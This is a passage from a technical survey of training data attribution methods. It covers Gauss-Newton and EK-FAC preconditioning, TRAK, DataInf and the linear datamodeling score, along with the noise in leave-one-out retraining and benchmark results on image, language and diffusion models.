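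Stopping training early has much the same effect as damping. In a flat direction, K steps at learning rate η multiply a push by about ηK, so they act like a damping of 1/(ηK). Four steps at a learning rate of 0.05 correspond to a damping of 5, close to the value of 6 at which A and C tie.

The damping λ has no standard value. Grosse and colleagues set it separately for each layer, at a tenth of the average curvature in that layer. The same rule would give a damping of 1 in the small data set, which keeps the right order but narrows C's lead. Values are also hard to compare across papers, because a damping of 0.01 on the average loss equals 0.01n on the loss summed over n examples. The same number can therefore be negligible in one paper and dominant in another.

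### Gauss-Newton and Fisher: a Hessian without negative curvature

Methods for neural networks rarely use the true Hessian. For a model with one output f, the Hessian of an example's loss has two parts:

∇²ℓ = ℓ″(f)∇f∇fᵀ + ℓ′(f)∇²f

The first part of the Hessian comes from the curvature of the loss as a function of the output, and the second from the curvature of the output as a function of the parameters. The Gauss-Newton approximation drops the second part. The usual losses are convex in the output, so the remaining part never has negative curvature, and any positive damping makes it invertible. The approximation also needs only first derivatives of the network. For a linear model the second part is zero, so the approximation is exact in the small data set.

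This change also alters what the score measures. Grosse and colleagues use the proximal Bregman response function, a definition proposed by Bae and colleagues in 2022. It describes how the finished model would change if it were adjusted to fit example i slightly better or worse, with one penalty for changing its outputs on the training data and another for moving its parameters. With the squared loss, the first penalty is half the squared change in each output. The damped Gauss-Newton score gives the exact rate of change in this problem for a tiny adjustment. The definition doesn't require training to have converged, because it penalises departures from the model's current outputs, whether or not those outputs fit the data. But it describes a change to the finished model, and Grosse and colleagues leave open how well it captures what happened during training.

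Grosse and colleagues note that the Gauss-Newton matrix equals the Fisher matrix for language models that predict the next token in the usual way. The Fisher matrix is the average of ggᵀ, where g is a loss gradient computed with a label drawn at random from the model's own predictions, so an analyst can estimate the Gauss-Newton matrix with ordinary backpropagation.

Using the real labels instead gives the empirical Fisher matrix, which can be quite different. Examples that the model fits well have short gradients, so this matrix underestimates the curvature in their directions. The two matrices happen to agree in the small data set because the model misses every target by 1. If A and B had targets of 3.5 and 2.5 instead, the Gauss-Newton curvature for w₁ would still be 18, but the empirical Fisher value would drop to 4.5. A's score would then be −1/12 with the Gauss-Newton matrix and −1/3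 with the empirical Fisher, while the true effect of removing A would be −1/6.

### EK-FAC: one small pair of matrices per layer

Even the Gauss-Newton matrix is too large to store, with more than 280 trillion entries for a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs. EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, avoids storing the full matrix by using the fact that each gradient in a linear layer is the outer product of an error δ and an activation vector a.

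1. It treats the layers separately, ignoring any curvature that involves weights from two layers at once.
2. In each layer, it averages aaᵀ over a sample of data to get a matrix U, and δδᵀ to get a matrix V, with errors computed from labels drawn from the model's predictions. It approximates the layer's curvature by the Kronecker product of U and V, which contains every entry of one multiplied by every entry of the other. This assumes that activations and errors are independent.
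3. It finds the eigenvectors of U and V, which are the directions along which each matrix only stretches or shrinks a vector. Pairing them gives one direction for every weight in the layer.
4. It measures the curvature along each of these directions afresh, as the average squared size of the sampled gradients in that direction. This is the eigenvalue correction, and it repairs some of the damage done by the independence assumption.
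5. To apply the preconditioner, it expresses the query's gradient in these directions, divides each entry by its measured curvature plus λ, and converts the result back.

An older method, K-FAC, omits the fourth step. Without damping, its score for two single-token examples in one layer is

(δ · V⁻¹δ′) × (a · U⁻¹a′)

In a linear layer, Grad-Dot is the product of error similarity and activation similarity. K-FAC keeps this form but gives less weight to patterns in either factor that are common across the data. An activation pattern found in nearly every text therefore adds little to the similarity of two passages that share it, while a rare one adds much more.

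For the 4,096-by-4,096 layer, the two sets of eigenvectors and the list of curvatures contain about 50 million numbers, three times the number of weights in the layer. The analyst fits them once per model and can then use them to precondition any number of queries.

Language models complicate the second step because a passage's gradient is a sum over its tokens. A passage of T tokens would have T times the curvature of one token if the tokens' contributions were independent, and T² times if they were identical. Real text is somewhere in between, and the factor probably varies with direction, since a passage's topic persists from token to token more than its grammar does. Grosse and colleagues fit U and V as if the tokens were independent, then use the gradients of whole passages to measure the curvatures in the fourth step.

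They applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters, but only to the feed-forward layers. They treated the attention layers and word embeddings as fixed, so the scores exclude any influence that passes through those weights.

Even with EK-FAC, the analyst has to compute a gradient for every candidate training passage. Grosse and colleagues shared that work across queries. They compressed each preconditioned query gradient to a rank-32 matrix in each layer, which made little difference to the scores and let them keep hundreds of queries in memory during a single pass through the training data.

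### TRAK and other methods that project first

Another approach is to shorten the gradients until the curvature matrix is small enough to invert directly. TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the best-known example. Wei and colleagues describe the version for a single model:

1. Choose a random matrix P with one row per parameter and k columns.
2. For each training example, compute the gradient of the model's output and multiply it by P to get a short vector φᵢ of k numbers. For a classifier, the output is the log-odds of the correct label, log(p/(1 − p)).
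3. Stack these vectors as the rows of a matrix Φ and invert ΦᵀΦ, which has only k rows and k columns.
4. Project the query's gradient in the same way to get φ_q, and compute the score.

With the sign chosen to match removal, the score is

TRAK(i) = (∂ℓᵢ/∂fᵢ) φ_q · (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ

For log-odds, the factor in front is −(1 − p), so an example that the model predicts with near certainty gets almost no influence. ΦᵀΦ is a Gauss-Newton matrix in the projected space, except that TRAK leaves out the factor ℓ″(f). Omitting it made little difference in practice. This version also has no damping, so ΦᵀΦ has no inverse if k exceeds the number of examples. The full method averages over several trained models.

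Without the projection, this formula would reproduce the influence function exactly in the small data set. But suppose P reduces the two parameters to one number by projecting onto the direction (1, 1). ΦᵀΦ is then the single number 10, so dividing by it rescales every example's score equally. A's score becomes −0.3 and C's becomes −0.1, the same order as in Grad-Dot. A projection to k dimensions can distinguish at most k levels of curvature, and each level mixes steep and flat directions of the original model.

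LoGra and TrackStar apply similar ideas to large language models. LoGra projects each layer's activations and errors separately before multiplying them, so it never has to store the full gradient in memory. TrackStar rescales the gradient using the optimiser's record of typical gradient sizes, projects it, applies a curvature correction and then scales the result to length 1, so its score is the cosine similarity between preconditioned gradients. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) groups LoGra with EK-FAC as methods based on the Fisher matrix, and TrackStar with TRAK as methods based on the Gauss-Newton matrix. For language models the two matrices are the same in theory, so the practical differences come from how each method estimates and compresses the matrix.

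### How much noise a projection adds

Random projection preserves inner products only on average. Each of the k coordinates gives a separate estimate of the cosine between two gradients, with an error of about 1 when the true cosine is near zero. Averaging the k estimates reduces the error to about 1/√k. Rubinstein and Hopkins use the same rule of thumb for the inner product of two random vectors. With the 8,192 dimensions that LESS uses, the error is about 0.011, and halving it would take four times as many dimensions.

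An error of 0.011 doesn't matter for a pair of gradients with a cosine of 0.3, but it can matter a great deal when the true cosines are small and there are many candidates. Suppose that one relevant example has a true cosine of 0.03 with the query, and that 270,000 others, about the number of candidates in LESS, have a true cosine of zero. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, about 900 of the irrelevant examples will score above 0.03 by chance. The relevant example, whose own score is just as noisy, has only about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in the top ten. Reducing the expected number of irrelevant examples that score above 0.03 to one would take about 22,000 dimensions.

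The same noise matters less when selecting a large share of the data. The cut-off for the top 5 per cent would be about 0.018, and the relevant example would exceed it roughly six times out of seven. Projection to 8,192 dimensions is therefore safer for selecting thousands of training examples than for tracing one output to a single document.

Projection noise can be worse for preconditioned scores. It is proportional to the full length of the gradients, including their components in steep directions. If the signal is in flat directions that make up only a small part of each gradient, the noise may exceed it before the curvature correction amplifies the signal.

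### DataInf: averaging the inverses

DataInf avoids inverting a large matrix by changing the order of two operations. Let gⱼ be the loss gradient of example j. In each layer, DataInf starts from the damped empirical Fisher matrix, whose inverse is

[(1/n) Σⱼ gⱼgⱼᵀ + λI]⁻¹

It then inverts each example's matrix separately and averages the results:

(1/n) Σⱼ (gⱼgⱼᵀ + λI)⁻¹

Each of these inverses has a simple formula, because gⱼgⱼᵀ has curvature in only one direction. Writing them out gives a score proportional to

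(1/λ) [∇q · gᵢ − (1/n) Σⱼ (∇q · gⱼ)(gⱼ · gᵢ) / (λ + ‖gⱼ‖²)]

Computing this takes only inner products between gradients. The first term is Grad-Dot, and the second is meant to correct it for curvature.

In the small data set, DataInf's correction is too weak to change the order. A damping of 1 on the summed loss equals 0.25 on the average loss. With that value, the proper inverse gives C a score 2.1 times A's, while DataInf gives A a score 2.6 times C's. Under DataInf, A's score stays more than twice C's at every level of damping. C and D provide no information about w₁, so their separate matrices have zero curvature along it, and each inverse contributes the maximum factor of 1/λ. These two large terms dominate the average and hide the curvature from A and B, which counts in full when the matrices are averaged before inversion.

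The problem is likely to be worse in a large model, where each example's matrix has rank one. Wei and colleagues found that DataInf's scores were close to those of Grad-Dot, which doesn't correct for curvature. The cosine similarity between the two sets of scores was typically above 0.95.

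## Leave-one-out retraining as a yardstick, and its noise

Researchers check these scores against true leave-one-out effects. These effects are easy to find in the small data set because the model has one best fit, which retraining always reaches. A neural network, however, starts from random parameters and trains on its examples in random order. Both are fixed by a number called the random seed, and changing it produces a different model from the same data.

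The usual remedy is to train twice from the same seed, with and without the example, and subtract one result from the other. Deleting the example from the data can reshuffle the batches, and the two models then differ for reasons unrelated to the example. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, avoided this by multiplying the example's loss by zero, which left every batch otherwise the same. Even then, the comparison gives the effect for only one seed, and another seed may give an effect of a different size or the opposite sign.

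### How many runs one removal takes

Suppose that the query's value varies between seeds with standard deviation s, and that removing an example changes its average by d. Train n models with the example and n without, all from different seeds. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of s√(2/n), which equals d when

n = 2(s/d)²

At that point the error is as large as the effect, and the measured effect still has the wrong sign about one time in six. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

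| True effect d | Runs per arm for an error of d | Runs per arm for an error of d/2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| s | 2 | 8 |
| s/5 | 50 | 200 |
| s/10 | 200 | 800 |
| s/100 | 20,000 | 80,000 |

The GPT2-small experiment in the first section used 50 seeds, so its error would be a fifth of the seed-to-seed variation if sharing seeds gave no benefit. Sharing seeds reduces this error if the two runs stay close together. If their outputs have a correlation of ρ across seeds, the number of runs needed for a given error is multiplied by 1 − ρ.

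The problem gets worse as data sets grow. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) compares Iris, a set of measurements of 150 flowers, with MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. One flower carries 0.67 per cent of the weight in the training loss, while one digit carries 0.0017 per cent. If the effect of removing one example shrinks in proportion and the variation between seeds stays the same, a data set 400 times as large needs 160,000 times as many runs.

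### Leave-one-out effects from different seeds

In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021) tested whether leave-one-out effects carry over from one seed to another. They trained small convolutional networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, using 1,000 images, and handwritten As from Bs, using about 800. For each of 200 test images, they scored every training image on two networks that differed only in their starting parameters, and correlated the two sets of scores. They also measured the overlap between the top tenth of each set, which would be 10 per cent by chance.

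| Score | Correlation, digits | Correlation, letters | Overlap of top tenth, digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out effect | 0.043 | 0.008 | 19% |
| Influence function, exact Hessian | 0.023 | 0.000 | 26% |
| TracIn, from checkpoints | 0.782 | 0.791 | 56% |
| Grad-Dot | 0.782 | 0.617 | 59% |
| GradSim | 0.955 | 0.963 | 55% |

A correlation of 0.043 means the two seeds share only about 4 per cent of the variation in measured effects. If the rest is independent noise, two separate averages would correlate at 0.8 only if each covered about 90 seeds for the digits, or about 500 for the letters. When Karthikeyan and Søgaard averaged over 20 models, also varying the data order, the correlation was 0.595 for the digits but only 0.007 for the letters.

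They concluded that leave-one-out is not a gold standard, because an example's influence depends on the state of the model and on the other examples. The gradient scores in the table are much more stable, but a stable score isn't necessarily accurate. For example, a score that compared only the pixels of two images would be perfectly stable but would ignore the model. If the true effect changes with the seed, a score that hardly changes can at best match the average effect.

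Nguyen and colleagues tested whether each leave-one-out effect could be distinguished from noise. They trained a two-layer convolutional network on 150 images of three digits, and again on 500 photographs from CIFAR-10. Using ten seeds and the last five checkpoints from each run gave them 50 models trained with each image and 50 trained without it. They ran a significance test for every pair of training and test images, 135,000 pairs for the digits and 250,000 for the photographs. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence that an effect is more than noise.

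| Training data and network | What varied between runs | Average p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 150 digits, convolutional | Starting parameters | 0.331 |
| 150 digits, convolutional | Batches | 0.025 |
| 500 photographs, convolutional | Starting parameters | 0.692 |
| 60,000 digits, convolutional | Starting parameters | 0.761 |
| 150 digits, transformer with LoRA | Batches | 0.786 |

Varying the starting parameters caused more noise than varying the order of the data. For the photographs, the paper gives an average of 0.487 in one table and 0.623 in another when the batches varied, both lower than when the starting parameters varied. The experiment on all 60,000 digits tested only 1,000 pairs because of the computation required.

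These p-values are more useful for comparing settings than for judging any single setting. If removal had no effect, a well-calibrated test would give an average of about 0.5. Averages above 0.7 suggest that the test was too strict, or that the pairs moved together by chance, since many share the same models.

Nguyen and colleagues did find some pairs of images with stable effects in the convolutional networks, but almost none in the transformer. They recommend limiting both attribution and its evaluation to such pairs. They also warn against overconfident methods, whose scores are more stable than the leave-one-out effects they estimate. On the 150 digits, GradSim had an average p-value of 0.003, compared with 0.331 for the leave-one-out effects.

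### Fragile influence functions, or a fragile measurement

Noise of this kind complicates the best-known criticism of influence functions. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence scores with retraining on networks of increasing size. For each test image, they removed the 40 training images with the highest influence scores, one at a time, and calculated the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes in the loss. All the networks below used weight decay, a penalty on large parameters.

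| Network | Digits, highest-loss test image | Digits, median-loss test image | Photographs, highest-loss | Photographs, median-loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small convolutional | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The small network has 2,600 parameters and LeNet has 44,000, while the VGG and ResNet models are much deeper. The correlations clearly decline with depth overall, but single entries are imprecise. Each covers only one test image, and a correlation over 40 examples has a standard error of about 0.16 when the true value is near zero.

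On Iris, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it, but VGG13 had a higher correlation on the highest-loss photograph without weight decay (0.73) than with it. In the small digit network, the scores were accurate only for the most influential training images and much worse for images near the 30th percentile of influence. Noise alone would produce that pattern, since smaller effects are harder to measure.

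To estimate the "true" effects in these tests, Basu and colleagues started from the finished parameters and trained without the image for about 6 per cent of the original number of steps. They report that retraining from scratch gave similar correlations in a check. The shorter procedure worked poorly on ImageNet, where the correlations for two test images were below 0.15. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model for two more passes on all the data, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. Removing one image out of 1.2 million is unlikely to change the loss that much. They suggested measuring the effects of groups of images instead.

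Epifano and colleagues repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of depth or width on accuracy, although the curvature of the loss did increase with the size of the network, as Basu and colleagues had reported. They also criticise two parts of the measurement. A rank correlation of 0.85 can hide large errors in the sizes of the effects. And when the digit network resumed training without an image, its test loss jumped about, which suggests that the network had left the minimum on which the influence calculation relies.

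This reply is only partly convincing. In the Iris experiment, Epifano and colleagues retrained only the top layer. With the layers below fixed, that is a convex problem, so depth may have had little opportunity to affect the result. On the larger data sets, they too found that accuracy dropped sharply as networks grew, and they acknowledge that they couldn't establish where the measurement fails. Their results weaken the claim that large networks make influence functions inaccurate, but don't show that the scores were right.

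### The linear datamodeling score

Removing many examples at once gives a larger signal. The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced with TRAK in 2023, uses this to test a whole set of attribution scores. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. Draw M random subsets S₁, …, S_M of the training data. In the usual version, they all contain the same fraction of the examples.
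2. Train a model on each subset and measure the query, q(θ(Sⱼ)).
3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores τᵢ of the examples in it.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the sums and the measurements:

LDS = rank correlation over j of ( Σ τᵢ for i in Sⱼ , q(θ(Sⱼ)) )

The result is an average over many queries. The sum covers the examples that stay in, so τᵢ has to estimate the effect of including an example, which is the leave-one-out effect with its sign reversed.

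The small data set has four subsets of three examples. Summing each method's scores over each subset gives an LDS of 0.6 for Grad-Dot, 0.89 for GradSim and 1 for the influence function. The influence function's scores are half the true size, but this doesn't lower its LDS, which is a rank correlation.

LDS is much less affected by noise than leave-one-out. Suppose a data set has 50,000 examples with additive effects of typical size r, and each subset contains a random half of them. The subsets' outputs then vary with a standard deviation of √(50,000 × ½ × ½) × r, or about 112r. If the seed-to-seed variation is 100r, measuring a single removal takes 20,000 runs per arm just to bring the error down to the size of the effect. But the outputs from two random halves already differ by about as much as the outputs from two seeds.

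The remaining noise limits the LDS that any method can reach. The next table shows the ordinary correlation that perfect scores would get in this example, depending on the share of the data in each subset and the number of seeds averaged per subset.

| Fraction of data kept | 1 seed | 5 seeds | 10 seeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 90% | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.58 |

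An LDS of 0.4 could therefore be poor in one paper and close to the ceiling in another. Methods are comparable when researchers test them on the same retrained models. The number of subsets also matters. With 100 subsets, the standard error of the LDS for one query is about 0.1 when the score is near zero. Averaging over queries reduces this error less than it seems to, because all the queries share the same models.

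The fraction also changes what LDS measures. If each example has the same independent chance of being in a subset, the best additive score for an example is its average effect across random subsets of the other examples. In the section on TracIn, the loss was 0.5 without either of two identical examples and 0 with at least one, so a copy lowers the loss only when the other is absent. With random halves, the other is absent half the time, so each copy's average effect is 0.25, the same as its credit under TracIn. The average effect is 0.05 when subsets keep 90 per cent of the data, and it approaches the leave-one-out effect of zero as the fraction approaches 1.

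With ten copies, random halves hardly help. The other nine are all absent from only one in 512 subsets, so each copy scores about 0.001, although the model depends on having at least one of them. *Concept-TRAK* (2025), a paper on image generators, rejects LDS for this reason. In its dataset of celebrity photographs, many attributes appear in more than half of the pictures, and a model can learn an attribute from a few pictures. Removing half of the data then changes little, and the effect may rise sharply only once nearly all the relevant pictures are gone. The paper describes the standard test as removing the most influential half, but random removal would leave even more of the relevant pictures.

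No set of individual scores can fully describe such effects. For the two copies, even the best additive scores have a correlation of only 0.82 with the true losses of random halves, without any noise from training. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) explains that models of the data with different joint effects can have identical individual scores, and LDS then can't distinguish them because it tests how useful the sums of those scores are.

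LDS is also a weak test of whether a method finds a single rare example. If one of the 50,000 examples has ten times the typical effect, it accounts for about 0.2 per cent of the variation between subsets. A method that scored it zero and got everything else right would still have a correlation of 0.999. Someone tracing a model's output to its source may care only about that example.

### Removing the top of the list

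A more direct test of the highest scores is to remove the top-ranked examples for a query, retrain, and see how much the model's output on that query changes. Yeh et al. and Barshan et al. tested their scores this way. The test needs a control that removes the same number of random examples, because any loss of data can change the output. The retraining also needs to be repeated with several seeds. In a variant, researchers remove examples until the prediction flips and count how many it took.

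Top-removal detects redundant groups better than LDS does, provided that the method being tested ranks the whole group highly. Karthikeyan and Søgaard give the example of two similar points where a classifier's decision boundary moves only if both are missing. Exact leave-one-out effects would do badly on this test because they are near zero for each point, so neither would reach the top of the list. Grad-Dot gives similar points similar scores, so it could put both there. A high score on this test is therefore not evidence that a method estimates single removals correctly.

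The top-removal test uses only the top of the ranking, and its retrained models are hard to reuse. LDS with 100 subsets and five seeds each takes 500 training runs, and the resulting models can be used to evaluate any method on any query. Comparing five methods on 100 queries by top-removal, with five seeds each, takes 2,500 runs for just one group size. The *DATE-LM* benchmark (2025) reduces the computation by evaluating whole applications. It scores a language model's training data against a set of reference examples, selects a subset, and measures how well that subset serves the task.

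### Proxy tasks

Even 500 training runs are too many for a large language model. *Bergson* (2026), which presents a software library for attribution, offers LDS for models that researchers can retrain hundreds of times. For larger models, it tests whether the scores retrieve made-up facts that entail the queried fact. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) warns that application tests, such as finding mislabelled examples or selecting data, give only a partial picture of a method's quality.

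Finding mislabelled data mainly tests self-influence, an easy case for gradient scores. The results can also depend on the random seed. When Nguyen and colleagues mislabelled 10 per cent of their training images, the share of these that a given method found varied widely between trained models. Averaging the scores over 50 models gave a more dependable ranking.

Karthikeyan and Søgaard also reject the plausibility tests of Hanawa and colleagues, because the most influential example need not share the query's class. They propose planting a known cause of errors in the training data instead. They added a small trigger pattern to 100 images of the digit 0 and labelled them as 1, so that the network learned to classify any 0 with the trigger as a 1. A good score should trace those errors to the altered images.

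When scores were averaged over 20 models, every method they tested passed for the digits. In the same test with letters, only GradSim and the two versions of TracIn passed. Grad-Dot failed there even though its scores were fairly stable. This test is better than a check on plausibility because the altered images, as a group, caused the errors. But the test uses a strong, artificial pattern shared by many examples, so a method that passes could still fail to find one ordinary document.

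### The distribution over training runs as the target

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat the variation between seeds as part of what attribution should explain. Each training run draws one model from a distribution that depends on the data, and removing an example changes the distribution. They define several kinds of influence by the way they compare the distributions of the query with and without the example:

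- Mean influence is the difference between the two averages.
- Variance influence is the increase in the spread when the example is missing.
- Wasserstein influence is the distance between the two distributions, in terms of how far one has to move probability to turn one into the other.

These can pick out different examples. In a small regression problem, removing one point changed the average prediction most. Removing its neighbour changed the average only modestly but made the predictions far more variable, and this neighbour had the highest Wasserstein influence. Mlodozeniec and colleagues interpret LDS as a test of mean influence, so finding this neighbour wouldn't raise a method's score. They propose versions of LDS that rank subsets by other changes in the distribution.

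One way to estimate the effect of removing training examples, without retraining, is to train a set of models on all the data, shift each one by its own estimated response to the removal, and use the shifted models in place of retrained ones. In a test on predicting the strength of concrete, models retrained without a group of examples gave outputs closer to those of the shifted models than to those of the original models.

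The shifts can be estimated with the unrolled derivative or with influence functions. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that the two agree in the long run, apart from movement in directions where the loss is flat, even when different runs end in different minima. The proof assumes that the learning rate decreases suitably, that training settles in a minimum rather than at a saddle point, and that the example's gradient has no component in the flat directions at that minimum. In the concrete experiment, the correlation between the two estimates rose to about 0.9 late in training.

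On this view, leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy", and a low correlation with a few retrained models doesn't prove that a method is wrong. This is a fair answer to Karthikeyan and Søgaard, whose gold standard might have become usable with enough seeds. It doesn't show that the methods are right, though. Mlodozeniec and colleagues report that common methods approximate the leave-one-out distribution well, but when removing one example barely changes the distribution, predicting no change would do almost as well. The concrete test is more informative because it compares the prediction with the unchanged models.

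## Tests against retraining

Logistic regression is the easiest case for attribution methods, because training has essentially one best solution and the random seed hardly matters. In the *dattri* benchmark, Deng and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier with 7,840 parameters on 5,000 images of handwritten digits. They retrained it 5,000 times, leaving out a different image each time, and correlated the changes in its output on 500 test images with the changes each method predicted. They also trained 50 models on random halves of the images to calculate the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between the summed attribution scores of the images in each half and the output of the model trained on that half.

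Every method did better than chance on both tests, but most influence functions did much better than Grad-Dot, GradSim and TracIn. The exception was a version based on Arnoldi iteration, which keeps only a few of the Hessian's directions. The influence function also came first on the four-example data set.

The results were much worse for a three-layer neural network with about 110,000 parameters, trained on the same digits. No method predicted the leave-one-out effects. Each effect came from a single retrained model, so training noise could have hidden the accuracy of even a perfect method. LDS is less sensitive to that noise, but it also fell sharply for most methods. TRAK, averaged over 50 models, did best.

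Deng and colleagues then calculated LDS for three larger networks: an image classifier with 4.8 million parameters, trained on 5,000 photographs from two classes; a music generator with 13.3 million parameters; and a small language model with 10.7 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare. Influence functions needed too much time or memory for these networks. Of the remaining methods, only TRAK had an LDS clearly above chance, and only when it used several models.

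### What averaging over models adds

TRAK differs from Grad-Dot in using a preconditioner and averaging over models. The benchmark varies the number of models only for TRAK, so it doesn't show how much of the gap Grad-Dot would close if it were averaged over 50 models too.

Even for logistic regression, TRAK had to average over 10 models to match influence functions. Averaging reduces the errors that come from training each model on a different random half of the images and from compressing gradients with a random projection. Different seeds can't explain much of the gain from averaging, since they lead to nearly the same classifier.

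For neural networks, the benefit of averaging depends on how much a method's scores vary between training runs. Suppose that scores from two runs have a correlation of ρ, and that the differences between runs are pure noise. Averaging over m runs then multiplies the correlation with the true effects by

√( m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) )

In the experiment by Karthikeyan and Søgaard described in the previous section, Grad-Dot scores for handwritten digits had a correlation of 0.78 between seeds. Averaging the scores over any number of models could therefore make them at most 13 per cent more accurate. Influence functions had a correlation of only 0.02, so averaging over ten models would make them nearly three times as accurate, and averaging over 50 nearly five times. An unstable method that is less accurate than Grad-Dot with one model may therefore be more accurate with 50.

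Training 50 models is rarely practical, so *dattri* also supports a method that needs less computation, the dropout ensemble. Dropout randomly disables some of a network's neurons. An analyst can apply it to one trained model with several random patterns and average the scores as if they came from different models. Deng and colleagues cite evidence that this gives a better trade-off between computation and accuracy than training separate models.

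### Which part of the Hessian approximation matters

To test whether a better preconditioner helps on its own, researchers have to change only the Hessian approximation. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) did this in *Better Hessians Matter*, using small neural networks trained on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. They varied training length and network depth and width, because each changes the approximations' errors.

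More accurate approximations of the Hessian consistently gave better scores. This wasn't guaranteed, because influence functions rely on assumptions that neural networks violate.

Hong and colleagues also tested the approximations in K-FAC one by one. Most of the loss in accuracy came from treating activations and errors as independent, and in particular from the curvature K-FAC assigns to each direction.

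K-FAC can misestimate curvature even in a layer with a single weight. Suppose the activation is 2 and the error 0 on half of the examples, and the activation is 0 and the error 2 on the rest. Every gradient is zero, so the average squared gradient is too. K-FAC instead multiplies the average squared activation, 2, by the average squared error, 2, and estimates a curvature of 4. If the large activations and large errors occurred on the same examples, the average squared gradient would be 8, but K-FAC's estimate would still be 4. EK-FAC measures the squared gradients directly and gets both cases right. In larger layers it still uses K-FAC's directions, so it can't correct any that are wrong.

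These experiments used only small networks, and the eigenvalue correction may matter less elsewhere. Sindlinger and colleagues tried it on GPT-2-type language models and found no clear improvement, so they used plain K-FAC. But they compressed the gradients first, normalised the scores, and judged the rankings by whether the top sentences had a chosen property, so each finding could hold in its own setting.

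Other methods improve on EK-FAC by using it as the starting point for an iterative calculation. Hong and colleagues cite one of these, ASTRA, as needing fewer iterations than estimators based on EK-FAC alone and giving more accurate attribution across several kinds of network.

### How close the exact derivative comes

SOURCE approximates the derivative through training, while MAGIC computes it exactly for one particular run. When *MAGIC* tested its scores by dropping a random 1 per cent of the training data and repeating the run, the LDS was close to 1. The scores also predicted the size of the test loss almost exactly. The other methods compared often had an LDS below 0.4.

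An LDS near 1 with 99 per cent of the data kept would be impossible if every retrained model had a new seed and the noise were as large as in the previous section's example. In that example, even perfect scores would reach an LDS of only 0.22 with one seed per subset. MAGIC avoids this limit by keeping the starting parameters and data order fixed.

The other methods are at a disadvantage in this test. A score averaged over seeds estimates the usual effect of removing examples, while the test measures the effect in one run, so some of the gap may come from this difference. The test does show that attribution can be almost perfect for small removals from a known run, and that poor results elsewhere aren't unavoidable when using derivatives.

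MAGIC's LDS falls as more data is dropped, up to 20 per cent, the largest fraction tested. The scores estimate only the effect of a tiny change in each example's weight. An error that halved every effect wouldn't lower a rank correlation, so the decline must come from interactions that differ between subsets, such as the combined effect of losing several similar examples.

Sindlinger and colleagues left both SOURCE and MAGIC out of their language-model tests, because neither scales well to many queries.

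### Diffusion models: the effect of the preconditioner alone

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise in many small steps. Training adds random noise to an image and adjusts the network to predict that noise. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise, averaged over noise levels, called timesteps. Computing the gradient at every timestep takes too much computation, so an analyst samples only some of them, and even the gradient for one image is an estimate.

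In *Diffusion Attribution Score*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024) compared attribution methods on models of this kind. For the CIFAR photographs, they used a network with 35.7 million parameters, trained on either 5,000 images from two classes (CIFAR-2) or all 50,000 images (CIFAR-10). For paintings from the ArtBench collection, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, by training 25.5 million added parameters on either 5,000 paintings in two styles or 12,500 in five. The table gives the LDS for held-out images, with gradients averaged over 100 timesteps.

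| Method | CIFAR-2 | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench, two styles | ArtBench, five styles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel similarity, cosine | 0.079 | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.051 | 0.014 | 0.160 | 0.100 |
| GradSim | 0.049 | 0.012 | 0.160 | 0.099 |
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.013 | 0.178 | 0.109 |
| TRAK | 0.236 | 0.136 | 0.273 | 0.210 |
| D-TRAK | 0.337 | 0.206 | 0.324 | 0.275 |
| DAS | 0.431 | 0.332 | 0.408 | 0.377 |

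TRAK here uses one trained model and gradients of the same loss as Grad-Dot, so its advantage comes mainly from the preconditioner. The preconditioner raises the LDS to almost five times Grad-Dot's on CIFAR-2 and almost ten times on CIFAR-10. It roughly doubles the score on the paintings, where Grad-Dot already does better.

Normalisation and extra checkpoints matter much less. GradSim performs almost identically to Grad-Dot on all four data sets, and TracIn improves on Grad-Dot by at most 0.018. Dividing by the size of the parameter change, as RelatIF does, leaves the LDS within 0.002 of TRAK's. On the photographs, all three plain gradient scores do worse than comparing pixels.

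The number of timesteps also affects the comparison. Increasing it from 10 to 100 raises TRAK's LDS on CIFAR-2 from 0.114 to 0.236, while Grad-Dot's stays at 0.051. TRAK may benefit more from the better gradient estimate because its preconditioner enlarges the gradient's components in flat directions, including any noise there. On the two-style paintings, Grad-Dot also improves, from 0.077 to 0.160.

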